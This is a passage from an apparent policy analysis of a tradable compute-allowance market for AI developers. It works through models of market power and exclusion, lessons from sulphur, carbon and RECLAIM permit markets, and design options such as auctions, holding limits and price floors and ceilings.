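The large developer uses 0.8 fewer units than it would under competitive trading. At 8 units, it values the next one at 6 and the small developers value it at 5, so the loss is ½ × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Market power therefore wastes only 0.4 of the 14.4 total gain from trading, but it also benefits the large developer at the small developers' expense. The large developer's gain rises from 11.52 to 12, while the small developers' combined gain falls from 2.88 to 2.

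Hahn (1981), an earlier version of the same analysis, proves that the loss is zero only if the powerful firm starts with exactly the number of allowances it will use. The loss grows as its allocation moves away from that number in either direction. A firm's market power therefore depends on how much it wants to buy or sell, and a very large user that doesn't need to trade has none. In principle, the authority could remove the problem by giving the large developer 8.8 allowances. Montero (2009), a survey of this literature titled *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, argues that regulators rarely know enough to do so, and that politics would stop them from constantly adjusting the allocation.

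The loss in the example is small because four other developers respond to the price. With n small developers of this kind, the loss from market power is 1/(n + 2)² of the possible gain, or 1/36 with four developers and 1/9 with only one.

Real AI developers probably would not take the price as given. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the five American developers' compute and Google DeepMind had 26%. The other three were also each big enough to notice their own effect on the price. Montero finds that Hahn's model extends badly to markets with several large firms. When there are two large firms and hardly any small ones, the extended model predicts almost no trade, although the large firms could bargain with each other.

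Malueg and Yates, whose work Montero reviews, modeled a market in which every firm is strategic. Each firm submits a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at each price, and a market maker finds the price that balances purchases and sales. Buyers understate what allowances are worth to them, and sellers overstate it. If each of the five developers can misstate the level of its schedule but not the slope, the model gives a price of exactly 5.2. However, the large developer buys only 3.84 units, and the loss is 0.58. An authority that watched only the price would not detect this loss.

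Montero doubts that result too, because firms could also misstate the slope, and the model would then probably have many possible outcomes. Theory therefore gives no firm prediction for a market of five. Field evidence is mixed. Hahn and Stavins report that some firms in a nitrogen oxide allowance market in the northeastern United States said in interviews that they had held back from trading to avoid moving the price. But in the American sulphur market, where four firms received 43% of the early allowances, researchers found no sign of manipulation.

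### Buying allowances to hold back rivals

Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, added a motive that Hahn left out. When firms that trade allowances also compete for the same customers, a firm can profit by making allowances scarce, because this raises its rivals' costs.

Suppose the large developer gains 3 for every unit of compute that its rivals can't use, perhaps because some of their customers switch to its models. It now values its next unit at 17 − Q instead of 14 − Q:

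17 − Q = 2 + Q/2, so Q = 10 and p = 5.5.

The large developer pays 5.5 for its last unit, which is worth only 4 in its own work. Each rival is left with 2.5 units. If the 3 per unit is purely money taken from rivals, the five developers together lose 0.9.

A large developer that buys allowances has a reason to buy fewer, which holds the price down, and a reason to buy more, which excludes rivals. If the gain from exclusion were 1.2 per unit, it would use exactly 8.8 units, the efficient amount. A large developer that sells allowances has two reasons to keep them, because selling fewer both raises the price and leaves less for rivals. In the table, the large developer's free allowances vary, and the small developers share the rest of the 20 equally.

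| Large developer's free allowances | Use with market power only | Loss | Use if it also gains 3 per unit denied | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 | 10.8 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 11.7 | 5.1 |

If the large developer wants to exclude rivals, the authority should therefore give it few or no free allowances, rather than the 8.8 in Hahn's remedy. Grandfathering is especially risky because it gives the most allowances to the largest past user.

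How much AI developers would gain from excluding rivals is unknown. The incentive should be strongest when two developers are far ahead of the rest. If there were five similar developers, one that paid to hold back a rival would share the benefit with the other three.

Exclusion is also hard to detect from trading records. In Montero's numerical example, two identical groups with equal starting allocations trade no permits, either under perfect competition or when a large firm has power over both the permit market and the product market. Permit and product prices are higher in the second case. An authority with a compute register could instead look for allowances that a developer bought and never used. Hahn and Stavins cite work showing that a dominant firm may choose to hold more permits than it needs.

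### What a single-period example leaves out

The example covers one compliance period, so nobody can save, or "bank", allowances. Montero reports a simulation, from his work with Liski, of a market in which firms can bank permits. When the large firm held the whole initial stock, it sold slowly, which pushed the starting price 55% above the competitive level and raised total costs by 28%. When it started with no stock and had to buy, it barely lowered the price, and costs rose by only 7%. The other firms knew it would have to buy more later, so they waited for a higher price. Unlimited banking would therefore mostly help a large developer that had received many free allowances, which is another reason to limit it.

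The example also treats every fraction of a unit as useful. But a training run may need a fixed amount of compute, and a seller who knows that a developer is 5 allowances short could ask for almost the full value of the run. Developers also don't know exactly how much compute a run will take, so cautious ones will keep spare allowances they might otherwise have sold. Five companies that trade every month could also learn to coordinate, for example by not bidding against each other.

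### Markets that had few firms

In 1981 Wisconsin allowed paper mills and municipal sewage works along part of the Fox River to trade permits for discharging organic waste. Early studies predicted that trading would save about $7 million a year. *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems* (Hahn, 1989) found that only one trade had taken place in six years, between a sewage works and a paper mill, and a single trade can't establish a market price.

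The Fox River is the closest match to AI in number of firms, with only six or seven in each zone where trading was possible. But its rules could have stopped trading however many firms there were. A buyer had to show that it needed the permits, and the state did not allow trades that only reduced operating costs, even though cutting costs is the main purpose of trading. Every trade also required the state to modify or reissue a permit. Permits lasted five years, and nobody knew how a trade would affect renewal. The Fox River is therefore strong evidence against restrictive trading rules, but weak evidence that seven firms can't trade.

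The United States introduced tradable allowances in 1988 for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Du Pont had 49% of American production, and together with Allied Signal it had 75%, so the industry was more concentrated than frontier AI is today. Hahn and Stavins report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered giving production allowances to importers as well, to reduce the producers' power over the price. It decided against this to keep administration and trading costs low.

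The country met its CFC limits, which shows only that the cap worked. Hahn and Stavins know of no study of how much trading saved and no empirical evidence on whether the producers manipulated the price. Under a later rule, summarised in EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*, companies used up tradable allowances when they produced or imported the chemicals. The rule's full text, EPA (1992), attached an "environmental offset" to domestic trades, which cancelled some of the allowances being traded. The offset helps the ozone layer but works like a tax on trading, so a compute market that already has too few trades should not use one.

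The United States has used the same method since 2022 for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses but strongly warm the climate. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2022) provides for an 85% reduction by 2036 through a fixed quantity of transferable allowances. The government's return to this method suggests that it was satisfied with the CFC scheme, but doesn't show that trading, rather than the cap, made that scheme succeed.

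The European Union limits fluorinated gases through quotas, and its rules for entrants attracted many new quota holders. Having more holders doesn't necessarily mean more competition, because several may belong to the same owner. Suppose an authority divides a reserve of 100 free allowances equally among ten applicants, who get 10 each. If one of them registers nine more companies as applicants, there are 19 applicants, and its group of ten receives about 53 allowances. A compute authority should therefore test for common control and require evidence of a planned training run before it gives an applicant anything from the reserve.

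### A laboratory test

Unlike these cases, experiments can isolate market power, because the experimenter sets each trader's costs. Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby (1995), in *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets*, had people buy and sell permits in one market and sell goods that were cheaper to make with permits in another. They tested whether a firm could use permits to manipulate the market for goods. Their four treatments varied the initial allocation and the market structure. In the first two, no firm could influence the price of the goods, so any manipulation had to come from Hahn's motive. A firm with power in the goods market also has the motive that Misiolek and Elder described.

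An authority could use this design to test its own rules before issuing any allowances. It would give five participants the values from the example, have them trade under each proposed rule, and compare the results with the efficient use of 8.8 and 2.8 units. The test would be cheap and could reveal rules that stop people from trading. It would show less about how hard a company with billions of dollars at stake would work to exclude a rival.

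### Auctions and compulsory consignment

The easiest improvement is to avoid obstructing trades. *Resources* recommends against requiring government approval before each trade and suggests that the authority could act as a broker. In a compute scheme, the authority can simply check that the seller owns the allowances and then record the transfer.

Regular auctions provide the missing prices. If the authority sold 5 of the 20 units every quarter, the auctions would produce four prices a year, each based on bids from all the developers. But auctions don't remove market power. Montero explains that when all buyers pay the same price, a large bidder gains by bidding low. It may even stay out of the auction and buy from the smaller bidders afterwards.

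In the example, a large developer that has to buy all its allowances holds the price down to 4.8, and the waste is 1.3, compared with 0.4 when each of the five developers receives 4 free allowances. If the large developer also gains 3 for each unit it denies the others, the waste under an auction is only 0.2. Among the free allocations in the table, only the one that gives the large developer nothing keeps waste that low. So when the authority mainly fears exclusion, an auction is safer than giving the large developer free allowances.

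Under compulsory consignment, developers receive allowances free but must offer all of them for sale at auction, and they keep the money. The large developer consigns 4 allowances, bids for about 8 and pays only for the difference. Its incentive to hold the price down is the same as with 4 free allowances and ordinary trading, so the loss stays at 0.4, but the auction produces a public price. Consignment also deals with the habit of keeping whatever one has, because a developer that does nothing sells its allowances. Murphy and Stranlund, cited by Hahn and Stavins, have suggested that this habit may explain low trading in some markets. The scheme can therefore start with consignment and reduce the free share over time.

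Montero has proposed a way to make large bidders bid honestly in an auction. Each bidder gets part of its payment back, so that it pays only what its allowances would have been worth to the other bidders. In the example, the large developer would buy 8.8 units at 5.2, for 45.8, and get 9.7 back. Each small developer would get back about 1. In Montero's simulation of five polluters on the Bío-Bío River in Chile, this kind of auction met the water-quality target for $6.2 million a year, including payments for permits, while uniform discharge limits cost $11.7 million.

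The rebate is a poor fit for AI, though. Politicians would have to defend giving by far the largest refund to the largest developer. The rebate also removes the higher price, which is the only restraint on exclusionary buying. If the large developer gained 3 from each unit it denied its rivals, it would buy 11.2 units and waste 3.6, compared with 0.2 in an ordinary auction.

### Holding limits, expiry and published prices

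A holding limit restricts how many allowances one developer may own. It directly counters exclusion, but the authority must set it without knowing what compute is worth to each developer. In the example with 4 free allowances each, exclusion causes a loss of 0.9. A limit of 9 would reduce that loss to almost nothing, while a limit of 6 would raise it to 4.9, because the large developer could no longer do its most valuable work. The limit should therefore be loose. It has to count allowances held by affiliates and those due under contracts for later delivery. The authority could allow a developer to exceed the limit for a training run reported in advance.

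If unused allowances expire, no developer can build up a large stock over several years. But expiry does little to stop a large developer from shutting out rivals within a compliance period, because rivals can't use the allowances it holds until they lapse. A better rule would let developers keep the allowances they expect to use and the small amount they may bank, and require them to offer the rest at the last auction before the period ends. This would also make a last-minute collapse in the price less likely. The authority can check developers' forecasts against the run reports.

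Published prices help developers plan and make it harder for one of them to exploit a poorly informed trading partner. The authority should publish the auction price at once and require developers to report the prices of private deals. A price based on only two or three deals should be treated with caution, because companies may have reasons to push it up or down. Kolstad and Wolak, whose study Montero reviews, found that Californian power companies used above-average prices for nitrogen oxide permits to justify higher bids in the electricity market. Similarly, if a compute scheme based fines on the last auction price, a developer that expected a shortfall would have a reason to push that price down. Basing fines on an average over several auctions would make this harder.

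### A standing offer from the authority

The authority could also promise to buy or sell allowances at any time at a stated price. If it offered to do both at exactly 5.2, no developer could influence the price, and the five would use 20 units in total. But it would have to know the right price beforehand. At a price of 4.7, total use would be

(14 − 4.7) + 4(8 − 4.7) = 22.5 units,

which is 12.5% above the cap. A single fixed price turns the scheme into something close to a tax.

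A wide gap between the authority's buying and selling prices is safer. Suppose the authority buys at 4 and sells at 7. If developers were trading competitively at 5.2, none of them would use the authority's offer. But the large developer would never have to pay more than 7, even in its first deal, when a small developer might otherwise hold out for 10. If trading stopped, the large developer could still buy 3 units from the authority. To stay within the cap, the authority would have to hold back those 3 units when it issued the allowances for the period.

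A standing offer also lets a new company buy allowances if all the existing developers refuse to sell to it, which is useful in a market that may go months without a trade. The authority should limit how much each developer can buy this way, or a rich one could buy up the whole reserve.

### Keeping training plans private

Suppose a developer with 60 allowances, each covering 10²⁴ FLOP, asks its rivals for another 170. The rivals now know that it is probably planning a run of up to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they can guess when. They might rush out a model of their own or demand a very high price. In the example, the large developer gains 11.5 from competitive trading, so it would stay out of the market if it would lose more than that by revealing its plans.

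Anonymous clearing reduces this problem. Each developer sends a clearing house a sealed schedule of how many allowances it wants at each price. The clearing house adds up the schedules, finds the price at which demand equals supply, and tells each developer only its own result. It also stands between buyers and sellers, so neither has to know or trust the other. A small developer in the example would learn that it had sold 1.2 allowances at 5.2, but not whether one rival or several had bought them.

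With only five participants, if the clearing house also published the trading volume of 4.8, the small developer could subtract its own sale and work out that the others had sold 3.6. The authority should therefore publish volumes only in ranges and after a long delay, as it would for compute reports. If developers come to the market only before a big run, taking part can also reveal their plans. Under compulsory consignment, they all take part in every auction, so a buyer doesn't stand out.

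Some information will leak anyway. Rivals can see data centres under construction, and the four sellers in the example could identify the buyer by sharing information with each other, which the rules should forbid. The clearing house's records would show every developer's plans, so they need the same legal protection and security as the compute register. Anonymity also does not remove market power. The model by Malueg and Yates already assumes a central market maker, and the five developers still trade a fifth less than they should.

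## The first years of an allowance market and how firms learn

Prices in an allowance market can stray far from forecasts in the first years. In the United States, sulphur dioxide allowances sold for less than half the price that a leading forecast had predicted. In Europe, the price of a carbon allowance fell by more than half within a week. In Los Angeles, a long surplus of nitrogen oxide allowances turned into a shortage, and the price rose sharply. Each time, people had misjudged how many allowances companies would need. Demand for compute would be harder to forecast because it grows much faster than demand for any of these allowances.

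### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

The Acid Rain Program began limiting sulphur dioxide from American coal power plants in 1995. Its first phase covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, which 61 utilities operated at 110 plants, according to Choices, a magazine on resource economics. Each allowance covered one ton of emissions, and utilities could bank unused ones.

*Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) compares the market price of allowances with a 1993 forecast of $273 by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Allowances sold for $131 at the first government auction, in March 1993, and the price had fallen to just under $70 by early 1996. The average for 1995 and 1996 was $105.

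Most of this gap came from cheaper rail transport. The government had let railways set their own rates from the late 1970s, and the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest fell so much that many plants switched to it to save money. In Montero and Ellerman's model, this explains 60% of the gap, or about $100. Another 27%, about $45, comes from investments that utilities could not undo. Suppose a utility expected allowances to cost $273 and built a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from exhaust gas, because scrubbing cost about $267 a ton. When allowances turned out to cost $105, the utility could not recover the construction cost. It kept the scrubber on as long as running it cost less than buying allowances. The utility therefore needed fewer allowances, which pushed the price down further. The rest of the gap comes from plants that joined the program voluntarily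 and from heavier use of the plants with scrubbers.

The model gives a price of $106, a dollar away from the observed average. But Montero and Ellerman already knew the price when they built the model, so the close match is not evidence that anyone could have forecast it.

Emissions fell further than the law required. The units that had to take part emitted 8.7 million tons in 1990 and 4.4 million in 1995. Together with the voluntary participants, they emitted 5.3 million tons in 1995 and held about 8.7 million allowances, leaving 39% unused. This surplus came partly from over-allocation, but utilities also cut emissions early to save allowances for the stricter limits that began in 2000. Ellerman and Montero's *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading* found this banking surprisingly efficient over the program's first seven years.

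Trading in sulfur dioxide allowances started slowly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1994 that most utilities were looking for savings inside their own plants, although many could have saved more by buying allowances. Bailey (1998), in *Intertemporal Pricing of Sulfur Dioxide Allowances*, counts 0.6 million allowances traded between separate companies through 1993, 4.7 million in 1995 and 7.7 million in 1997. Nearly half of the allowances traded by 1997 were for use in later years.

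More trading did not lower costs at first. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) compared what utilities spent with the lowest cost of reaching the same emissions, and with the cost under a uniform limit on emissions per unit of fuel burned.

| Cost in millions of 1995 dollars | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| What utilities spent | 832 | 910 |
| Uniform limit | 802 | 777 |
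| Cheapest possible | 552 | 571 |
| Savings missed | 280 | 339 |

By these estimates, the utilities spent more in both years than they would have under the uniform limit. Some of the missed savings may not have been achievable, because the model leaves out short-term costs, such as those of changing coal contracts.

The market price did not show that many utilities were missing savings. Allowances traded at about $90, close to what cutting one more ton would have cost in the cheapest solution ($101 in 1995 and $71 in 1996). Carlson and colleagues explain that the utilities that traded set this price, while many others stayed out of the market. An authority that wants to know whether a compute market works would therefore have to look at who trades and what each developer gives up by not trading, as well as at the price.

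The program did better in the long run. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Nearly every company complied. The fine was $2,000 for each missing allowance, about 19 times the average early price. Schmalensee and Stavins put the cost savings at 15% to 90%, depending mainly on which conventional rule they compare the program with.

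### The first phase of the European carbon market

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 with a three-year trial phase. Ellerman and Buchner's *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2006) found that companies received allowances for 2,088 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first year and emitted 2,007 million. The surplus was 81 million, or 3.9% of the allowances.

Nobody knew the companies' total emissions until the spring of 2006. Each company could measure its own emissions, but traders could only guess at everyone else's, and most of them expected a shortage. On 25 April the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced emissions well below their allocations. Similar news followed from France and part of Belgium, and Spain's shortage was smaller than expected. The price fell from €29.20 on Monday 24 April to €13.35 that Friday. It reached €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's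 *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006), and then recovered to around €15 for the summer. Companies could not carry first-phase allowances into the second phase, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007.

A surplus of allowances doesn't show how much a market has reduced emissions. Europe's surplus in 2005 was 81 million allowances, regardless of what companies would have emitted without the market. If they would have emitted 2,100 million tonnes, they avoided 93 million, and the cap was slightly below what they would otherwise have emitted. If they would have emitted 2,050 million tonnes, they avoided only 43 million, and governments handed out 38 million more allowances than companies would have needed without the market.

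The answer therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) made such an estimate from older industrial emissions data. It concluded that some countries had received too many allowances and others too few, and that companies had reduced emissions in some places and increased them in others. Energy Risk's *Is the EU ETS working?* considered generous allocation the larger cause of the 2005 surplus. One reason it gave was that a surplus of more than 60 million allowances remained in 2006, when emissions rose by about 1%.

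Companies had a reason to trade despite the overall surplus, because allowances were spread unevenly across countries. Lithuanian companies received about twice as many allowances as they used, while British companies were 36 million short.

Christoph treats the crash as an early mistake that regulators fixed by tightening the cap, and notes that emissions covered by the market have since fallen by roughly 47%. But some of that fall would have happened without the market.

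### RECLAIM in Los Angeles

In 1994, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area opened RECLAIM, a market in allowances for nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides from power plants, refineries and factories. The regulator based the first allocations on years of high production before a recession, so companies had more allowances than they needed. The cap shrank every year, but few companies had a reason to install pollution controls while allowances were cheap, and the surplus became a shortage.

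In 2000, California ran short of electricity, and old gas-fired plants around Los Angeles ran far more than usual. They needed many more nitrogen oxide allowances just as the cap was falling to the level of actual emissions. Installing controls takes many months, and companies had no stock of old allowances because RECLAIM did not allow banking. The price rose from a few thousand dollars a ton in 1999 to tens of thousands in 2000. In 2001 the regulator removed the large power plants from the general market.

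The European crash mostly hurt companies that had bought allowances at a high price. RECLAIM's shortage was more serious, because a company that can't get allowances must stop operating or break the rules. The early surplus made the shortage worse by giving companies little reason to prepare.

### Four things firms have to learn

A company that has never needed allowances has to learn to measure its use, decide what an allowance is worth, buy and sell allowances, and find cheaper ways to comply.

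Before the Acid Rain Program, utilities estimated their sulphur dioxide emissions from the fuel they burned. The program required a monitor on every smokestack, and Carlson and colleagues report that measured emissions in 1995 were about 7% higher than the estimates. A cap based on the old estimates was therefore about 7% tighter than it looked.

Compute baselines could also be inaccurate. Suppose developers use rough formulas to report a baseline of 1,000 units, and the authority sets a cap of 1,200. If developers later find from better logs that the baseline was really 1,070, the cap allows 12% growth, not 20%. The authority should require the same counting method for the baseline and for compliance, or convert the baseline whenever the method changes.

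**Valuing an allowance.** At the government's 1996 auction, three years after its first, companies still disagreed widely about what an allowance was worth. EPA's *1996 SO2 Allowance Auction* lists bids from $39 to $300 for the same kind of allowance. The clearing price was $66.05, so the highest bidder offered more than four times what it needed to. The average winning bid, $68.14, was much closer to the clearing price, but it mostly reflects one experienced buyer, the energy trader Enron, which bought 72% of the allowances.

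Companies also have to decide how many spare allowances to hold. Bailey explains that an allowance usable this year protects its owner if emissions turn out higher than expected, so it should cost more than one that is usable only from next year. In her model,

price today of a later allowance = price of a current allowance − value of the protection.

If a current allowance costs $100 and the protection it provides is worth $3, a later one sells for $97. This gap narrows as developers get better at predicting their needs. A compute authority could use the gap as a rough sign of how well developers are learning, if they trade often enough to produce both prices.

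**Organising trade.** Allowances were a financial asset that the utilities had never handled before. Some state regulators agreed in advance that utilities could charge customers for scrubbers, but didn't say whether they could charge them for allowances. Carlson and colleagues think such rules may have discouraged trading, while Montero and Ellerman cite research that found little evidence of this.

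European companies could put off trading by using next year's allowances to cover this year's emissions. Ellerman and Buchner cite an analysis of Italian plants that were short by a total of 43.3 million allowances in 2005. The plants covered 7.8 million by borrowing from their own 2006 allowances, and only 7.0 million came from other countries. Borrowing happened to save money, because a company that waited could buy allowances after the price crashed.

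AI developers would get much less practice than the utilities did. A developer that buys allowances once a year would make only five purchases in five years. Regular auctions in which every developer takes part would help them gain practice faster.

**Complying at lower cost.** According to Carlson and colleagues, utilities could have saved $443 million in 1995 by switching to low-sulphur coal that was cheaper than what they were burning, and they achieved a quarter of that saving. In 1996 the possible saving was $644 million, and they achieved half. Utilities also learned to get more out of equipment they already had. Plants fitted with scrubbers ran at an average of 62% of capacity between 1988 and 1994 and 79% between 1995 and 1997, while the other first-phase plants went only from 56% to 60%.

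What a developer would learn depends on the unit of the allowance. If allowances cover chip-hours, a developer can save them by keeping its chips busier. If they cover FLOP, keeping chips busier saves nothing, because the number of operations stays the same. To save allowances, the developer would have to end failing runs sooner, run smaller experiments or find better algorithms.

### Telling learning apart from other causes

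Compliance can get cheaper without anyone learning anything, for example when brokers lower their fees or fuel prices fall. The sulphur market is the best market for separating these causes because researchers have figures for each.

Bailey reports that brokers charged $1.75 per allowance in mid-1994 and $0.50 in early 1997. Even if utilities had bought all of the roughly 5.3 million allowances they needed for 1995 at the higher fee, they would have paid brokers only $9.3 million, about 3% of the $280 million in savings they missed that year. Broker fees can't explain why so many utilities stayed out of the market, though the time spent finding a partner and negotiating a contract may have added to the cost of trading.

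Cheaper coal lowered costs far more than technical improvements did. Carlson and colleagues estimate that in the decade before 1995, falling fuel costs cut the typical cost of removing another ton of sulphur dioxide by about $200, and technical improvements cut it by almost $50. Most of these savings came before the market opened, and they would have made a uniform limit cheaper too. In 1997 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that trading had brought costs down, citing allowance prices below $100 when industry had once predicted $1,500. Carlson and colleagues reject this argument. The comparison shows only that the old prediction was too high.

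Some of the remaining improvement was probably learning. Between 1995 and 1996, utilities doubled the share of possible coal savings that they achieved, and trade between companies kept growing. But even without learning, utilities would have switched more coal in the second year if their old contracts had expired. Total missed savings also rose, from $280 million to $339 million, partly because utilities made more use of plants with expensive scrubbers. Two years of data are too few to show how quickly companies learn.

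*An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues, 1998) concluded that an efficient market developed within a few years, but that companies had invested too much because they expected higher prices. A company can thus become good at trading while still paying for an early mistake. For AI developers, such a mistake might be signing a long contract for data centres that they don't have enough allowances to use.

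### Did chip controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

Bornstein and Bedi use DeepSeek as their main example of a developer learning to use less compute when it becomes scarce. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and they credit this pressure for DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts and of a method for compressing the information a model keeps about earlier text. They also cite policy analyses that describe the controls as a push towards efficiency.

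DeepSeek's experience offers some support for this. The company trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had modified for export to China by slowing the links between them, and it designed its training software to send less data over those links. A developer with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this.

However, other explanations fit the same facts. Developers everywhere want to save money, and Bornstein and Bedi mention that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold without any chip controls, though part of that reduction could come from cleaner electricity. Google researchers had also published mixture-of-experts language models before the first of these controls. DeepSeek's savings also look larger than they were, because V3's budget leaves out its teacher model.

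DeepSeek's success alone can't show whether chip restrictions make developers more efficient. Other Chinese developers faced the same controls, and DeepSeek became the famous example because it did unusually well. A fair test would compare efficiency gains at many developers with and without restricted access to chips, as the pollution studies compared companies that had to report with those that did not.

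Even if export controls clearly made developers more efficient, that would be weak evidence that allowances would too. Bornstein and Bedi infer that "small, and much less severe" incentives could steer companies towards efficiency. But a developer under export controls may be unable to get more chips at any price, while one in an allowance market can buy more allowances. If allowances are cheap, buying them is easier than redesigning the training method.

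An authority should still allow for the possibility that Bornstein and Bedi are right that scarcity speeds up efficiency. Developers could then need fewer allowances than a forecast based on past use suggests, which would lower the price, as cheap low-sulphur coal did. Or they might use the saved compute to train better models, and demand would hardly change.

### Why forecasts could be further off for compute

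Kumar and Manning's forecast, described earlier, assumes that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Both figures date from 2024 or 2025. They indicate roughly how fast compute is growing, though neither measures exactly what an allowance market would cover, which is all the compute that a few developers use for development.

Suppose developers used 1,000 units last year, and the authority sets a cap of 4,000 because it expects fourfold growth and wants to start without restricting anyone.

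| Actual growth in demand | Demand after one year | Cap compared with demand | After two years at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,000 | 33% too large | 78% too large |
| 4-fold | 4,000 | Exact | Exact |
| 4.5-fold | 4,500 | 11% too small | 21% too small |
| 5-fold | 5,000 | 20% too small | 36% too small |

The surplus in the European market's first year was only about 4% of demand, but the price fell by more than half when the news came out. This was partly because traders had expected a shortage, so the same surplus might do less damage elsewhere. But a surplus of a third would leave allowances almost worthless unless developers could bank them, and a shortage of a fifth could force a developer to cancel a large run.

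A market with few companies also loses the benefit of averaging. If each company's demand typically differs from its forecast by 30%, and these errors are independent, the typical error in the total for n equal companies is

30% / √n.

That is about 4% for 61 companies and 13% for five. Errors that affect everyone, such as a shortage of chips, don't average out. Training runs are also large relative to the market. In the example, a single run of 230 units that slips from December to January moves compute equal to 23% of the previous year's total into the next compliance period.

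Better information would reduce these errors, but the authority would have to get it quickly. The Europeans waited more than a year for their first reliable total. A compute authority that receives a final report 30 days after each large run could publish a running industry total every quarter, expressed as a wide range. Bad news would then come out more gradually, but developers would reveal a little more about their current work than if the authority waited a year to publish.

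### A sequence for starting the market

A careful start-up plan can limit the damage from errors of this size, though it cannot remove them. It would begin with an audited baseline, then run a trial, then set caps for short periods until the authority has some experience, but each of these precautions has drawbacks.

To set an audited baseline, the authority first collects and checks a full year of compute totals. This guards against the kind of measurement error seen in the sulphur program and against developers who exaggerate their compute use to get more free allowances. The main drawback is delay. If compute use grows fourfold a year, an industry with a baseline of 1,000 units already uses 4,000 by the time the audits are finished. The authority therefore needs developers' latest run reports as well as the audited totals.

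For six months, developers would receive, trade and hand in trial allowances without being fined for having too few. They could still be punished for false reports. The trial would show whether the registry, auctions and counting rules work.

A trial without penalties would not show what allowances are worth, because developers would have no reason to pay for them. It would also leave compute unrestricted for another six months, and developers might move runs forward to finish them before the real market opens. If they did, use would be unusually high during the trial and unusually low afterwards, so the authority should not base the first binding cap on the trial alone.

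European governments set allocations for the whole three-year trial phase of the EU carbon market, so they could not correct the surplus of allowances until the second phase began in 2008. A compute authority could set the cap one year at a time for the first two years, and only then start publishing caps several years ahead. Periods shorter than a year would let the authority adjust faster, but they would suit large training runs poorly.

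The drawback of yearly caps is that a company that must order chips and power two years ahead would not know whether it could use them. The authority could lessen this uncertainty by publishing the range in which it expects to set the next cap. It should keep to that range unless its forecast proves badly wrong.

**Limits on carrying trial allowances forward.** If demand grows only threefold in the example, developers end the year with 1,000 unused allowances. Keeping them all would let developers exceed the next year's cap by 1,000 units, and one forecasting mistake would weaken the scheme for years. Trial allowances should therefore expire when the trial ends, and a developer should be able to bank only a small share of its allowances from the first binding years.

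If allowances expire at the end of each period, their price falls to almost nothing once everyone knows there is a surplus, as happened in the European market. Developers then have no reason to economise until the next period starts. The sulphur market avoided this with unlimited banking, and its price stayed well above zero even though companies left 39% of the first year's allowances unused. An authority that limits banking for safety reasons needs another way to support the price.

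**A price floor and ceiling.** The ceiling is the selling price in the standing offer described earlier. The simplest floor is a minimum auction price, with the authority keeping any allowances that would sell for less. The five developers from the previous section use a total of 46 − 5p units at a price of p, so a cap of 20 units gives a price of 5.2. Suppose the authority sets a floor of 4.2 and a ceiling of 6.2.

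If every developer turns out to value each unit 2 less than expected, total demand is 36 − 5p, and without a floor the price would drop to 3.2. With the floor, developers use

36 − 5 × 4.2 = 15 units,

and the authority keeps the other 5 allowances. The floor thus gives developers a reason to keep economising, but it also stops them from using compute that the cap would have permitted. It works only if the authority sells at least 5 of the allowances itself. If it has given all of them away, it must buy 5 back, which costs it 21.

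If every developer values each unit 2 more than expected, demand is 56 − 5p, and without a ceiling the price would rise to 7.2. At the ceiling price, developers want

56 − 5 × 6.2 = 25 units.

If the authority sells firms as many extra allowances as they ask for at the ceiling price, total use exceeds the cap by 25%. In a year of high demand, the scheme then becomes a tax of 6.2 per unit. That may be acceptable if the aim is to raise the cost of compute, but not if the cap is the most compute that the government considers safe.

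A limited reserve is a compromise. If the authority offers only 3 extra allowances, developers use 23 units and the price settles at 6.6, above the intended ceiling but below 7.2. If the authority instead takes those 3 allowances out of the original 20 in advance, total use stays within the cap even in a year of high demand, but the price returns to 7.2 once the reserve is gone. The authority has to decide beforehand whether to let the price rise above the ceiling or let use exceed the cap.

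Schmalensee and Stavins point out that the sulphur market gave regulators an immediate measure of the cost of cutting another ton, but the program's design did not let them change the cap in response. Before trading starts, a compute scheme should set a date for its first review, such as the end of the second binding year. By then the authority would have two years of audited totals and about eight quarterly auction prices to compare with its forecasts.

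A review of the cap creates uncertainty. Developers that hope for a looser cap may delay investments in efficiency and spend money on lobbying instead. Developers may also sell banked allowances early if they fear the authority will cancel them. In the sulphur market, trading virtually collapsed because of later court decisions and new regulations. The law can reduce the uncertainty by naming the evidence the review will use and limiting how far the cap can move in one step. It should also protect allowances that developers have already bought, even if the authority then needs longer to correct a mistake.

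## Taxes, fixed limits and required shares as alternatives to trading

A regulator that doubts whether five to ten developers can sustain a market in compute allowances could instead tax compute, give each developer a fixed limit, set the same ceiling on every training run, or require developers to use a share of their compute for safety research or for serving customers. Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, although competition law may forbid it.

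### Prices against quantities

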